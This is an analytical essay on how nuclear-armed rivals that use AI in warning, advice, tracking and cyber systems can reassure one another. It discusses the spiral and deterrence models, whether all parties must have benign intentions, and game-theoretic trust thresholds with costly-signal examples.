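# Reassurance between nuclear-armed rivals that use AI: benign intentions, verification and the other conditions

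## Reassurance, confidence-building and AI in nuclear forces

Nuclear-armed states deter one another by threatening retaliation, but the threat works only if the threatened state also believes that restraint will keep it safe. A government that expects an attack whatever it does gains nothing by holding back and may strike first. *Reassurance in the Age of AI*, a commentary by Ngô Di Lân for the British defence institute RUSI, quotes the strategist Thomas Schelling's example of a gunman whose warning, "One more step and I shoot", deters nobody unless it carries the promise "And if you stop, I won't".

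Reassurance is the work of making that promise believable. It means convincing an adversary that no attack will come so long as it refrains from the behaviour that the threat is there to deter. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a RAND Corporation paper based on three workshops with nuclear and AI specialists, separate it from two neighbouring aims. Deterrence dissuades an adversary from doing something it wants to do. Assurance convinces allies that a promise to defend them is credible. (Everyday usage is looser, and many writers speak of "reassuring" allies too.)

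Assuring allies can work against reassuring rivals. Denis Healey, a former British defence minister, reckoned that American retaliation needed only five per cent credibility to deter the Russians but ninety-five per cent to satisfy the Europeans. The United States built a very large arsenal partly to satisfy the Europeans. That arsenal led Soviet leaders to suspect preparations for a first strike.

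That episode is an example of the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make another less safe, even if neither wants to attack. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) see the same dynamic in military AI, where one nuclear power's apparent technical lead can unsettle another's calculations about deterrence. Capabilities are easier to see than intentions, so even if a state has no plan to use a new weapon against its rival, the rival cannot be sure of that.

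Confidence-building measures are the usual practical response. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes them as flexible tools for reducing ambiguity and mistrust between states or for preventing escalation. Examples include hotlines between capitals and advance notice of missile tests. Arms control restricts how many weapons a state may build, what it may test and where it may deploy them, whereas confidence-building measures reduce secrecy or improve communication without limiting the arsenal. Most are voluntary, which makes them easier to agree on but also easier to abandon. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, traces them to the Cold War, when they served rivals that shared an interest in avoiding accidental war, and says they could now include agreements on human involvement in early warning.

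### Retaliation, warning and command

A nuclear state most needs to believe that it has second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A government that trusts this ability can wait when the signals are unclear. Accurate missiles long ago made fixed silos vulnerable, so the major powers also put warheads on submarines and on launchers that move by road or rail. Both depend on concealment. Lin (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that submarines survive by being very small vessels in very large oceans.

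A government that is less confident its nuclear forces would survive an attack may turn to launch on warning, a posture in which missiles may leave their silos on sensor evidence of an attack, before any warhead lands. American officials tend to call this "launch under attack", which Su and colleagues consider misleading because the American missiles would be launched before anything had exploded. The United States keeps the option to launch on warning, and outside analysts attribute a similar posture to Russia. The US government says that China may be moving the same way and cites its new silos as evidence. Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of China's rocket force, wrote in 2020 that China could retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed, though his statement is not official policy.

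The danger in this posture is a false alarm. In November 1979 somebody loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer, which then showed an attack. In 1983 the Soviet Oko satellite system reported incoming American missiles, but the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and reported a malfunction.

Warnings and orders both travel through nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3: the sensors, networks, procedures and people through which a state warns, directs and restrains its nuclear forces. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, lists the five functions that US policy assigns to it:

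- detecting an attack and working out what kind it is
- adapting nuclear plans
- bringing the president and advisers into conference
- receiving and carrying out the president's orders
- managing the forces

A nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system has to ensure that weapons will always fire on a valid order and never without one. Its boundaries are hard to define. According to Shanahan (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and far more conventional sensors and networks feed into them or could. Su and colleagues report that in Chinese usage the term refers mainly to software and applications for technical command systems. A promise to keep AI "out of NC3" could therefore cover quite different things in Washington and Beijing.

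### Where AI comes in

The word "AI" also needs care, because it covers two kinds of system. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, points out that nuclear-armed states have used rule-based programs in these systems since the Cold War. Such programs follow instructions people wrote in advance, whereas current models learn their behaviour from data, and even their developers struggle to trace how they reach a given answer. Some uses of the newer kind are routine and probably harmless. For example, TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI* reported in August 2026 on plans for a single AI interface to the maintenance records of the ageing Minuteman III missile, which sit in some 60 disconnected systems. The uses that matter for reassurance are early warning, advice to decision-makers, tracking of the rival's forces, and cyber operations.

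Little is publicly known about any of the four. Lin wrote in June 2025 that nobody outside government knows how any particular country uses AI for any particular task in nuclear command. Three months later, Shanahan, a US lieutenant general, found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3, though he thought it "all but certain" that AI would enter through neighbouring systems. His first finding now looks too strong for the United States, where at least one direct use, in cyber defence, is under way. It holds up better for the decision to launch. Most of the published information is American, so a lack of reports about Russia or China is weak evidence that nothing is happening there.

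Early warning involves deciding whether signals from satellites and radars amount to an attack. The United States has used computers to help with this since the Cold War, first to filter cluttered radar returns and later to recognise the infrared signature of a missile plume. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the present US systems as semi-automated and treats better AI processing and presentation of warning data as a future development. Hays reports exploratory work on combining data from several sensors so that operators can tell a launch from space debris or a solar reflection. Hays also reports experiments by the Missile Defense Agency on picking out missile trajectories in clutter. Neither is a fielded system for nuclear warning.

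According to the Pentagon, China is building a layered network of satellites and long-range radars. Su and colleagues found in October 2025 that AI had not yet been directly associated with launch-on-warning efforts in China or elsewhere, so China's use of AI for warning is still only suspected. There is even less public evidence on whether Russia uses AI for this purpose.

AI could be useful here because missiles fly fast, and recognising a launch sooner would give leaders longer to think. But Horowitz notes that there is no large set of real nuclear attacks to train on, so developers would have to rely on simulated ones. Another problem is that a realistic training tape, like the one in 1979, supplies exactly the sensor data that a real attack would produce. Lin concludes that an AI integrating the 1979 data would almost certainly have declared the attack real, because the evidence that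 it was false was not in the data.

AI could advise decision-makers by laying out options in a crisis or modelling how an adversary might answer a given move. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, stated an American intention to use AI for such support in March 2025, when he told the Senate that his command would use it to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He spoke of opportunities to bring AI into the nuclear systems architecture, and promised a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use. Congress had already stated in the defence act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out such a decision requires positive human action. Hays finds no explicit American policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

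Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, and that the US military used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in its recent operations in Iran. If Shanahan is right about how AI's influence spreads, the lower priority of nuclear uses is less reassuring than it sounds. An assessment that analysts draft with a language model for a conventional purpose can end up in the material used to prepare nuclear advice, and its readers may not know that AI was involved.

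China's military aims to use AI at every level of operations, which it calls "intelligentised" warfare, but how far that extends to nuclear advice is not public. Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia had taken no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons by October 2025, although Western studies find broad support among Russian experts for a central role for humans.

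Russia also inherited Perimetr, a late Soviet system for guaranteeing retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. Soviet planners reportedly considered a fully automatic version but settled on one that would pass launch authority to officers in the field. Geist and Lohn cite Russian media accounts that Perimetr still exists and uses some form of AI. Those accounts are hearsay, and specialists disagree about how the original system worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

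**Finding and tracking the rival's forces.** In the late 1980s an American research project, the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, tried to use the AI of the day to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombing Soviet mobile missile launchers. More recent American projects could serve the same purpose, though that is not their stated aim. Project Maven, which began in 2017, applies AI to surveillance data to detect objects faster. Task Force Ocean, a US Navy research effort, set out to build oceanographic datasets and train software to outperform people at tracking.

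According to Geist and Lohn, the United States wants to be able to track the mobile launchers of a minor nuclear power, and Russia and China fear that the technique would develop into a threat to them. It is doubtful at present that it could. Horowitz points out that a launcher can move after it is sighted and before the weapon arrives, and that small underwater drones lack the power and communications to follow submarines in real time. A 2024 report from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which Su and colleagues discuss, raised the same worry about US forces. It warned that AI and better sensors could expose US missile submarines, and argued for adding mobile land-based missiles.

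Russia's best-known response to its own fears is Poseidon, a nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed underwater drone that would steer itself past American defences. Russian television showed a slide of it in 2015, when it was called Status-6. Geist and Lohn think Russia probably meant it as a last-ditch means of retaliation, while Western observers saw it as a doomsday machine. Horowitz reports continuing dispute about whether it exists and how close it is to deployment.

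The clearest public case of AI inside NC3 today is cyber defense. Scharre and Depp cite cybersecurity as their example of continuing American progress in the nuclear field. Hays describes Pentagon-funded research on software agents that would autonomously defend critical networks, even after an attack had degraded them.

Much less is known about offensive uses. Su and colleagues expect AI to strengthen cyber operations against an adversary's NC3 before any launch, and they warn that an intruder could corrupt the data used to train a warning or advisory system. A 2021 joint study by Chinese and American experts identified several ways hacking between their countries could go wrong even without AI. A spy who enters a nuclear command network to gather intelligence may look like a saboteur. An attack on a system with both civilian and military uses may accidentally affect nuclear operations,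 and a third party could stage an intrusion to provoke a conflict. States keep such operations secret, so outsiders can only guess whether any of the three powers has used AI against a rival's nuclear command.

### The claim about benign intentions

This kind of secrecy harms the state that keeps it. Shanahan argues that the perception that a country is handing part of its nuclear command to AI could be destabilising, whether or not it is true. Geist and Lohn describe a more hopeful possibility, in which AI helps improve intelligence and makes it hard for anyone to prepare an attack in secret. Better-informed allies would need less convincing, and the United States could make do with a smaller arsenal, which would in turn reassure its adversaries.

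They attach conditions to this. All sides would need equivalent access to such intelligence, and officials would need good reason to be confident in it. Rival states' intentions would also "need to be genuinely benign".

The paper requires benign intentions only in one optimistic chain of events. A broader claim is that reassurance between nuclear rivals works only if all of them have benign intentions. Ngô comes close to making this true by definition, since he describes reassurance as credibly signalling that one's intentions are benign. Horowitz's account of confidence-building requires only that both sides want to avoid an accidental war. The difference matters in practice because, under the broader claim, a government that cannot tell whether its rival's intentions are benign cannot tell whether reassurance will work.

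## What "benign intentions" means and when it is required

A benign state would rather cooperate with a cooperating rival than exploit it, while a hostile state would exploit that rival if it could. These definitions come from two games that *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses to describe governments choosing between restraint and arms. In the Stag Hunt, hunters who all stay at their posts trap a stag and eat well. A hunter who chases a rabbit instead eats less well and leaves the others with nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, each player does best by cheating while the other cooperates.

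If cooperating means staying disarmed and defecting means arming, the two kinds of state rank the four possible outcomes like this:

| Outcome | Benign state (Stag Hunt) | Hostile state (Prisoner's Dilemma) |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay disarmed | 1st | 2nd |
| It arms and the rival does not | 2nd | 1st |
| Both arm | 3rd | 3rd |
| The rival arms and it does not | 4th | 4th |

Only the top two rows differ between the benign and the hostile state. Both states dislike an arms race and dread being the only one without weapons. A benign state that expects its rival to arm will arm too, and will then look like a hostile state from outside.

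*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) expresses the same idea in payoffs. Each state gets 1 from peace and 0 from mutual conflict. A state gets *g* if it attacks a rival that holds back, and −*l* if it holds back while the rival attacks. A "normal" state has *g* below 1, so it prefers peace to attacking a rival that holds back. A "bad" state always attacks, as would a state with *g* above 1.

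The size of *g* depends partly on what a government wants and partly on how well a first strike would work. On this definition, the same government could therefore count as benign with one set of weapons and hostile with another, which is a slightly odd use of "intentions". *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) includes this effect in its model, where two countries are in a Stag Hunt when military technology favours the defender and in a Prisoner's Dilemma when it favours the attacker.

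Intentions in this sense are separate from capabilities. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that big could also raid coasts and seize colonies. As Jervis points out, this made German trade and colonies vulnerable to the British fleet whether or not Britain intended it. Analysts can also focus on capabilities and ignore intentions. *Comparing Deterrence in Europe and Asia* (2021), from the Dutch security institute HCSS, argues that people sort deterrence into "nuclear" and "conventional", which are means of fighting, and pay too little attention to why states decide to go to war.

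Current policy is also a poor guide to intentions. According to *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026), a hostile state that is too weak to act has good reason to behave well until it is stronger. A state content with its borders may still try to control land beyond them because it fears losing supplies in a war. Secrecy is ambiguous too. *Military Transparency Is Overrated* (The Diplomat, 2014) reports one defence of China's military secrecy, which is that a weaker country needs it as protection from a much stronger one.

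A state also doesn't have to be friendly to be benign. In Yoder's account, the compatibility of two states depends on how far apart their aims are and how much they care about the difference. Two governments that dislike each other can be quite compatible if neither would give up much to get its way. Compatibility can also vary by issue. Yoder notes that the United States knows it disagrees with China over Taiwan but is unsure whether China will uphold or challenge the existing economic order. Asking whether China is benign is therefore not very useful unless one specifies the issue.

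Jervis observes in *Deterrence and Perception* that leaders know others' intentions are hard to read but generally believe that their own are clear, especially when they have no plans to expand. A government that thinks its goodwill is obvious will not put much effort into demonstrating it.

### The spiral model and the deterrence model

Two governments can agree on what a hostile state is and still disagree about whether they face one. In 1976 Jervis described two diagnoses that lead to opposite policies. MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* compares them.

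In the spiral model, a state threatens or punishes its rival and expects better behaviour in return, but the rival becomes frightened or angry and acts more aggressively. The first state concludes it was too mild and punishes harder. Two countries with only minor differences can reach the brink of war this way, and the model's remedy is conciliation. Part of the cause is psychological. Policymakers underestimate how aggressive their own conduct is, believe circumstances forced it on them, and assume the other side knows this, so they mistake its reaction for unprovoked malice. The usual example is the arms race before 1914, which the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, later blamed on each side reading the other's preparations as hostile.

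In the deterrence model, the mistake is to concede and the remedy is to stand firm early. After a concession, the rival decides that its threats have worked and makes more of them. When the conceding state finally stands firm, the rival doesn't believe it and goes too far. Hitler's calculation in September 1939 fits this pattern fairly well. According to Jervis, Hitler expected Britain and France to declare war over Poland but doubted that they would keep fighting once Poland had fallen.

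The two models give different advice about small acts of conciliation, such as offering a hotline or advance notice of missile tests. In the spiral model, such an offer could interrupt the cycle. In the deterrence model, it may look like weakness to the aggressor, a danger that He (2025), in *US-China Reassurance*, also sees between Washington and Beijing. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, notes that the deterrence model also assumes the aggressor already understands that the defender has no hostile intentions toward it. Reassuring such a rival achieves nothing because it isn't afraid.

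How could a government tell which model applies? The handout from MIT OpenCourseWare suggests asking:

- whether the rival has large aims beyond those it declares, and whether it sees itself as an aggressor
- whether its claims are legitimate, and whether it believes they are
- how strong it is, since a strong state is more likely to think that its threats produced the concession
- whether the thing it wants would help it to take more later

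A rival's self-image matters because some aggressors, such as Germany under Wilhelm II, forget each act of aggression as soon as it is over. Conciliation may still be the safer course with them. For confidence-building, the most useful question is how much a measure gives the rival to build on. Notice of a missile test gives it almost nothing, while detailed data on how well one's own warning sensors work might give it a good deal.

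Glaser distinguishes between whether an adversary is greedy, meaning that it wants to expand for reasons other than safety, and whether it is insecure. The spiral model describes a state that is insecure but not greedy, and the deterrence model describes one that is greedy but secure. Neither covers a state that is both greedy and insecure, which Glaser considers the most important omission. Threats would make such a state more afraid, and concessions would encourage it to expand. One option is for the defender to build forces that are good at defending and bad at attacking. Glaser notes that a purely defensive strategy has most of the features of a cooperative policy even if only one state adopts it. This option is less readily available with nuclear weapons because the same missile can be used for retaliation or a first strike.

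Information may also be of limited use in a spiral. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera criticises Jervis for not separating spirals with different causes. In one type, a state takes steps for its own security knowing that they also threaten others. Better information about that state's motives would not remove the threat.

### The argument that every party must be benign

People who say that confidence-building requires benign intentions on all sides seldom spell out why. The best case for the claim has three premises:

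1. Confidence-building measures work by changing what rivals believe about each other's intentions.
2. Accurate information about a hostile state makes its rival more afraid.
3. A hostile state can use a measure to mislead its rival or to gain an advantage over it.

The argument for requiring all parties to be benign is that a reassurance measure fails if any of them is hostile. A hostile party that tells the truth makes its rival more afraid, and one that lies successfully calms a government that ought to be worried. The argument is valid, so any weakness must be in its premises.

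**Beliefs about intentions.** The first premise is true of some measures and false of others. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, attributes the need for such measures to states' imperfect knowledge of each other's capabilities *or* intentions. It describes their benefit as more predictable behaviour, which does not require a rival to have benign intentions. A 1998 handbook from the Stimson Center, an American security institute, lists aims such as controlling escalation and creating "firebreaks" that guarantee a pause before fighting starts. A pause gives both governments time to find out what happened, whatever each thinks of the other.

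The obvious historical test is the set of European Cold War agreements under which NATO and the Warsaw Pact notified each other of large military exercises. Hughes (2024), in *Is security still the chiefest enemy?*, finds little sign that they produced confidence in either side's benign intentions. Each side's attention shifted from the other's intentions to its military capabilities, and exercises remained a source of conflict. If the first premise were a complete account of reassurance, the agreements would count as a plain failure, and Hughes does think they fell short of their potential.

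But NATO had other aims for these agreements. Hughes quotes a list the alliance drew up in 1983, which included making it difficult for Eastern countries both to comply with the agreements and to mount an effective surprise attack. An agreement that achieved this would protect the West even from a Soviet government that wanted to attack, because preparing in secret would mean breaking the rules. The 1996 agreement between China and India, which forbids either side to open fire within two kilometres of their disputed frontier, also doesn't depend on benign intentions. Hughes credits it with a crucial role in containing the 2020 clashes in the Galwan Valley, although relations between the two countries are clearly not trusting.

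Even these measures depend on a belief about intentions, but a narrow one. If a government uses the hotline to say that a missile launch was a mistake, the message is useless unless the other side accepts it. The listener has to believe that the caller doesn't want a nuclear war today, but can still think very badly of the caller's ambitions.

**Accurate information and fear.** The second premise does not distinguish between what a state wants and what it is doing. In the spring of 1990, violence in Kashmir brought India and Pakistan close to a crisis. India moved troops into the region, but its army chief, General V. N. Sharma, kept his tanks behind the Indira Gandhi Canal to signal that they would not cross the border. According to the Stimson Center, both countries also let American observers monitor their deployments. The observers could tell from the tanks' positions whether an invasion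 was imminent, without knowing either government's intentions. It is less clear how much this contributed to the peaceful outcome.

More generally, news about a rival raises fear only if it is worse than what the government had already assumed. If a government assumes an attack is coming, most of what it could learn would be good news. The premise is strongest when a state has been too trusting and discovers preparations for war. The discovery doesn't reassure the state, but it leaves the state much better off.

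Openness can do harm when a country is weak or the rivals are unequal, even if the other party is not hostile. Acton (2012), writing about nuclear disarmament, warns that greater transparency could set off an arms build-up or make nuclear use more likely. For instance, a country that reveals how few of its missiles would survive an attack may feel it has to build more. Geist and Lohn expect similar trouble if one rival gets much better intelligence than the other, because the weaker side would probably consider itself unacceptably vulnerable and become more suspicious.

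The third premise, that a hostile state can profit from deceit, is correct. Hostile states often have strong incentives to pose as benign, and a measure that gives them information or makes their rival less cautious can help them. But the premise doesn't establish how much they can gain. That depends on the measure, and governments can choose measures that limit the loss. For example, a state that cheats on advance notice of missile tests gains very little.

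The loss also depends on how well the other side could withstand a betrayal. Jervis argues that a state can wait and see what its rival does if a surprise attack cannot destroy it. Similarly, American opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a temporary Soviet lead, while the programme's supporters thought such a lead would almost certainly be catastrophic. The two camps could have agreed about Soviet intentions and still reached opposite conclusions, because they disagreed about how much harm a misjudgement would do.

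So the argument that parties must be benign applies to measures under which a state gives up something it would badly miss if its rival cheated, such as warheads or the ability to hide its submarines, but not necessarily to others. Practice is broadly in line with this. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, urged the Biden administration to pursue new confidence-building measures with China and Russia while describing the scope of both countries' intentions as largely unknown. *Open Hearts, Open Minds* (Miall and Shibata, 2020) asks whether such measures should come first in Northeast Asia, where distrust is high. *Costly Signals*, a paper on Russia and Ukraine from GCSP, a Geneva security institute, offers one reason to say yes, since it treats small steps as a way to test whether a party's stated willingness to talk is genuine. A government that insisted on proof of good intentions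 before taking such steps would forgo that test.

### A strong requirement and a weak one

"Benign intentions" can refer to two requirements. The strong one is that no party wants to change the political order by force, so none plans to take a neighbour's territory or coerce it with nuclear threats. The weak one is that all parties want to avoid an accidental nuclear war. Rivals meet the weak requirement if they are in a Stag Hunt over accidental war, even if they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma over everything else.

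Most of the practical literature, including Horowitz's account of confidence-building, requires only the weak version of benign intentions. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* allows that war can occur even in a stable relationship, so long as one side chooses it deliberately. Geist and Lohn likewise describe the United States, Russia and China as sharing an interest in deterring attacks on their own homelands while each seeks regional advantages at the others' expense.

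This helps explain why Geist and Lohn asked for "genuinely benign" intentions in their optimistic scenario of shrinking arsenals. Each round of cuts leaves a state with fewer weapons to fall back on if it has misjudged the other side. Cuts therefore call for something close to the strong requirement, unlike advance notice of a missile test.

Yoder's account of when states try to reassure each other is also hard to reconcile with the strong version, because none of its three conditions requires a benign sender. There must be uncertainty about the sender's goals, because parties who already know that their goals are compatible don't need reassurance. The sender's goals must not be *too* incompatible with the receiver's, or the sender will pursue them anyway. And the receiver must be able to protect itself in ways that hurt the sender, since otherwise the sender has no reason to reassure it.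 A moderately hostile sender will also send reassuring signals, which is why the receiver has trouble believing them.

A state can meet the weak requirement but fail the strong one. An example is a government that would seize a neighbour's territory, relying on its nuclear weapons to keep outsiders away, but would never fire those weapons first. Western governments feared something like this in Cold War Europe. Geist and Lohn explain that mutual vulnerability deterred a Soviet strike on the United States but weakened the American promise to defend Europe, because the Soviet Union could have invaded with conventional forces and left Washington to choose between capitulation and all-out nuclear war.

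A hotline to a government without benign intentions is still worth having, because that government has as much reason as any other to avoid a launch by mistake. Broader reassurance is riskier, because a government that feels sure a regional war will stay limited may be more willing to start one. Geist and Lohn worry that trusting AI to predict escalation would embolden an aggressor for the same reason. An aggressor's promise never to use nuclear weapons first is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the country it invades might use them first. In one scenario from the workshops behind their paper, Pakistan used tactical nuclear weapons to make an invading Indian force withdraw.

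A state may be benign only until it fears losing its arsenal. Such a state meets both requirements on an ordinary day, but in a crisis fear alone can change how it acts, even if its wishes stay the same. Jervis compares it to a hunter who will starve if he misses a meal, and so may chase the rabbit even though he prefers venison and trusts his companions. Glaser makes the related point that a state with no interest in expansion may still be willing to start a war for its own security, so others may need to deter it.

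The weak requirement doesn't help here, because a strike launched out of fear is deliberate even if the fear was mistaken. This state needs confidence that its weapons would survive. For example, by Geist and Lohn's account, Russia expected around 2000 to keep its forces safe by relying on mobile missiles. Worry about American threats to those missiles then seems to have led it to invest in the Sarmat, a large missile in a fixed silo that it would probably have to launch during an attack. This is a 2018 reading of Russian motives by outsiders, but if it is right, the risk of a mistaken launch rose for reasons that have little to do with whether Russia is benign.

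In the remaining case, the government is benign but one of its military services is not. The phrase "a state's intentions" is then inadequate because the state has at least two sets of them. During the Cuban missile crisis, the US Navy harassed Soviet submarines without authorisation. Jervis thinks this probably helped by persuading Soviet leaders that the confrontation was too dangerous to continue, though he considers such luck uncommon. If Soviet leaders had believed that President Kennedy ordered the harassment, they might have drawn a much worse conclusion.

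A government can only keep promises that it can make its own forces follow, so its sincerity is not enough for either version of the requirement. But divisions within a rival state can also be a reason to offer a reassurance measure. Glaser argues that a rival's policy can change because power shifts between domestic factions, without any individual changing their mind. He writes that militaries generally appear to favour offensive policies, and cites a suggestion that arms control talks could strengthen the role of civilians in Soviet defence policy. A measure could therefore work by helping the benign faction win arguments at home.

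### Whether a state can know its rival's intentions

Even the weak requirement is about what other governments want, and offensive realists deny that anyone can be sure of that. John Mearsheimer, the best known of them, assumes that states can never be certain about each other's intentions, and that great powers are rational and put survival first. He concludes that they will fear one another, rely on themselves and seek as much power as they can get. On this view, two states that want only safety may still be unable to cooperate. Defensive realists such as Glaser accept the uncertainty but reject the conclusion. They think that two states seeking security should not find it hard to cooperate once they recognise each other as such, and that uncertainty alone doesn't make this impossible.

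Mearsheimer's premise is hard to dispute, and one of the best reasons for it is that even honest leaders cannot bind their successors. Jervis notes that minds change, new leaders take power and new opportunities arise, so even perfect knowledge of a rival's present wishes would be little help in predicting its wishes in ten years. This problem is more serious for nuclear forces than for most weapons because nuclear forces last for decades.

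The offensive realists also have some formal support. Acharya and Ramsay show that cooperation can fail even when each country is certain that the other is trustworthy, meaning that it would answer cooperation with cooperation. In their model, each country gets a slightly noisy reading of whether military technology favours attack or defence. A country whose reading clearly favours attack will defect. A country whose reading slightly favours defence worries that its rival's reading favours attack and that the rival will defect, so it defects too. A country whose reading favours defence a little more then worries about a rival in that position, and so on, until no country cooperates at any reading. Cooperation still fails if one side can send a message beforehand.

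This result holds only if defecting is not too risky. In the simplest versions of the model, this means that cooperating with a rival that defects is worse than defecting needlessly against one that cooperates. That seems plausible for a state that a surprise attack could disarm, but much less plausible for one that could retaliate after any attack, since being deceived would harm it less. The proof therefore supports pessimism about vulnerable arsenals more than about nuclear rivals in general.

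Researchers also disagree about how often benign states end up in conflict. Using a model in which states interact once, Andrew Kydd concluded that tragic spirals between states that seek only security are probably a small share of conflicts. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that this need not hold when rivals deal with each other repeatedly. If neither side knows how the other perceived its last move, a single misreading can start a long conflict, and the chance of this can stay substantial even as misreadings become very rare. Their examples include Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan as Speaker of the US House, which most Americans saw as consistent with existing policy and China saw as a major escalation.

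The defensive realists seem to have the better argument about what follows from uncertainty. Mearsheimer is right that a government can't be certain of its rival's intentions, but a government that thinks its rival is probably benign is in a very different position from one that thinks it probably isn't. Calling both "uncertain" ignores that difference. How confident a government has to be depends on what it would lose by being wrong. If its forces could survive a betrayal, it can cooperate on fairly thin evidence. Otherwise, its rival has to offer evidence that a hostile state would have trouble faking.

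## How a state can show that its intentions are benign

The easiest way for a state to show benign intentions is to declare them, but a hostile state would make the same declaration. Suppose a state announces that it will never use AI to hunt its rival's missile submarines. If the rival believes this and relaxes, a benign state gets the mutual restraint it wanted and a hostile state gets an easier target. Since both gain from being believed, both make the announcement, and the rival can't use it to tell them apart. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk.

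In *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2026) prove that talk alone cannot convey any information in their model, whether one side speaks or both do, because every kind of sender wants the listener to hold back. Talk can also fail in Acharya and Ramsay's model, even if both states can speak.

Diplomacy is more effective in other models. In 2004 the economists Baliga and Sjöström showed that talk can make an arms race much less likely if very few states are determined to arm whatever happens. The two results differ mainly in what the states are unsure about. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, states don't know how costly their rival finds it to arm, whereas in Acharya and Ramsay's they don't know whether military technology favours the attacker, which affects both sides at once. New military technology such as AI seems to raise the second kind of doubt at least as much as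 the first.

### How much trust is enough

In the model of reassurance that Andrew Kydd published in 2000 and developed in a 2005 book, "trust" is the probability, *p*, that the rival is benign, and the question is how high *p* has to be.

Let *R* be a state's payoff when both sides cooperate, *T* its payoff when it exploits a cooperating rival, *P* its payoff when both defect, and *S* its payoff when the rival exploits it. Assume for now that a benign rival cooperates and a hostile one defects. Cooperating then pays *pR* + (1 − *p*)*S* on average, and defecting pays *pT* + (1 − *p*)*P*. Cooperating is the better choice when

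*p*(*R* − *T*) > (1 − *p*)(*P* − *S*)

The left side is what the state gains by cooperating with a benign rival, weighted by the chance that it faces one. The right side is what it loses by cooperating with a hostile rival, weighted in the same way. Solving for *p* gives the trust threshold, the lowest probability that the rival is benign at which cooperating pays better than not cooperating:

threshold = (*P* − *S*) / ((*R* − *T*) + (*P* − *S*))

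With *R* = 4, *T* = 3, *P* = 2 and *S* = 0, the state gains 1 if its trust is justified and loses 2 if it isn't, so the threshold is 2/3. If AI helps the rival find mobile missiles, a state that lets down its guard could lose most of its arsenal. If that lowers *S* to −4, the loss from misplaced trust grows from 2 to 6 and the threshold rises to 6/7, or about 0.86. A government that put the chance of a benign rival at 0.75 would have cooperated before the change but would refuse afterwards, even though its opinion of the rival had not changed.

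The payoffs are invented, and only the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain matters. For a hostile state, *T* is greater than *R*, so it gains nothing by cooperating in a single encounter, however much it trusts its rival.

Some benign rivals will defect out of fear, so it is optimistic to assume that they always cooperate. If one benign rival in ten defected, the first threshold would rise from 0.67 to 0.74.

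### What a signal adds

A government below the threshold needs evidence. Suppose that every benign state would send a certain signal and that a hostile state would imitate it with probability *m*. After seeing the signal, the government should revise its trust to

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*m*)

This is Bayes' rule. For example, if *p* is 0.4, then out of 100 possible rivals, 40 are benign and 60 are hostile. All 40 benign rivals send the signal, and if *m* is 0.25, so do 15 of the hostile ones. Of these 55 senders, 40 are benign, so trust rises to 0.73. That is above the first threshold of 0.67 but below the second of 0.86.

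A signal that is harder to imitate raises trust more. If *m* is 0.1, only 6 hostile rivals send it and trust rises to 0.87, just enough for the higher threshold. With *p* = 0.4, *m* can be no higher than 1/3 to meet the lower threshold and no higher than 1/9 to meet the higher one. So if AI makes betrayal more dangerous, signals that used to be enough may no longer be, even though hostile states find them no easier to fake. Cheap talk, where *m* is 1, leaves trust at 0.4.

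A signal is also weaker when some benign states are too afraid to send it. If only half of them sent it, then at *m* = 0.25 there would be 20 benign senders and 15 hostile ones, and trust would reach only 0.57.

### Why the cost must fall more heavily on the hostile state

A gesture that is equally burdensome for both kinds of state may not distinguish them at all, so a heavy burden alone does not guarantee a low *m*.

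Suppose a benign state has the payoffs above and a hostile state has the top two swapped, so that it gets 4 from exploiting its rival and 3 from mutual cooperation. Each faces a benign rival that will cooperate only if a signal convinces it that the sender is benign. Without the signal, both sides defect and the sender gets 2. With it, the benign sender gets 4 from mutual cooperation and the hostile sender gets 4 from exploitation, before subtracting any loss from sending the signal. Being believed therefore raises either sender's payoff by 2, so both will send the signal if doing so takes less than 2 from them, and neither will if it takes more. A hostile state that got 6 from exploitation would accept a larger loss than the benign state to send the signal. With the original payoffs, a signal that took 1 from the benign state and 3 from the hostile state would distinguish them, because only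 the benign state would send it.

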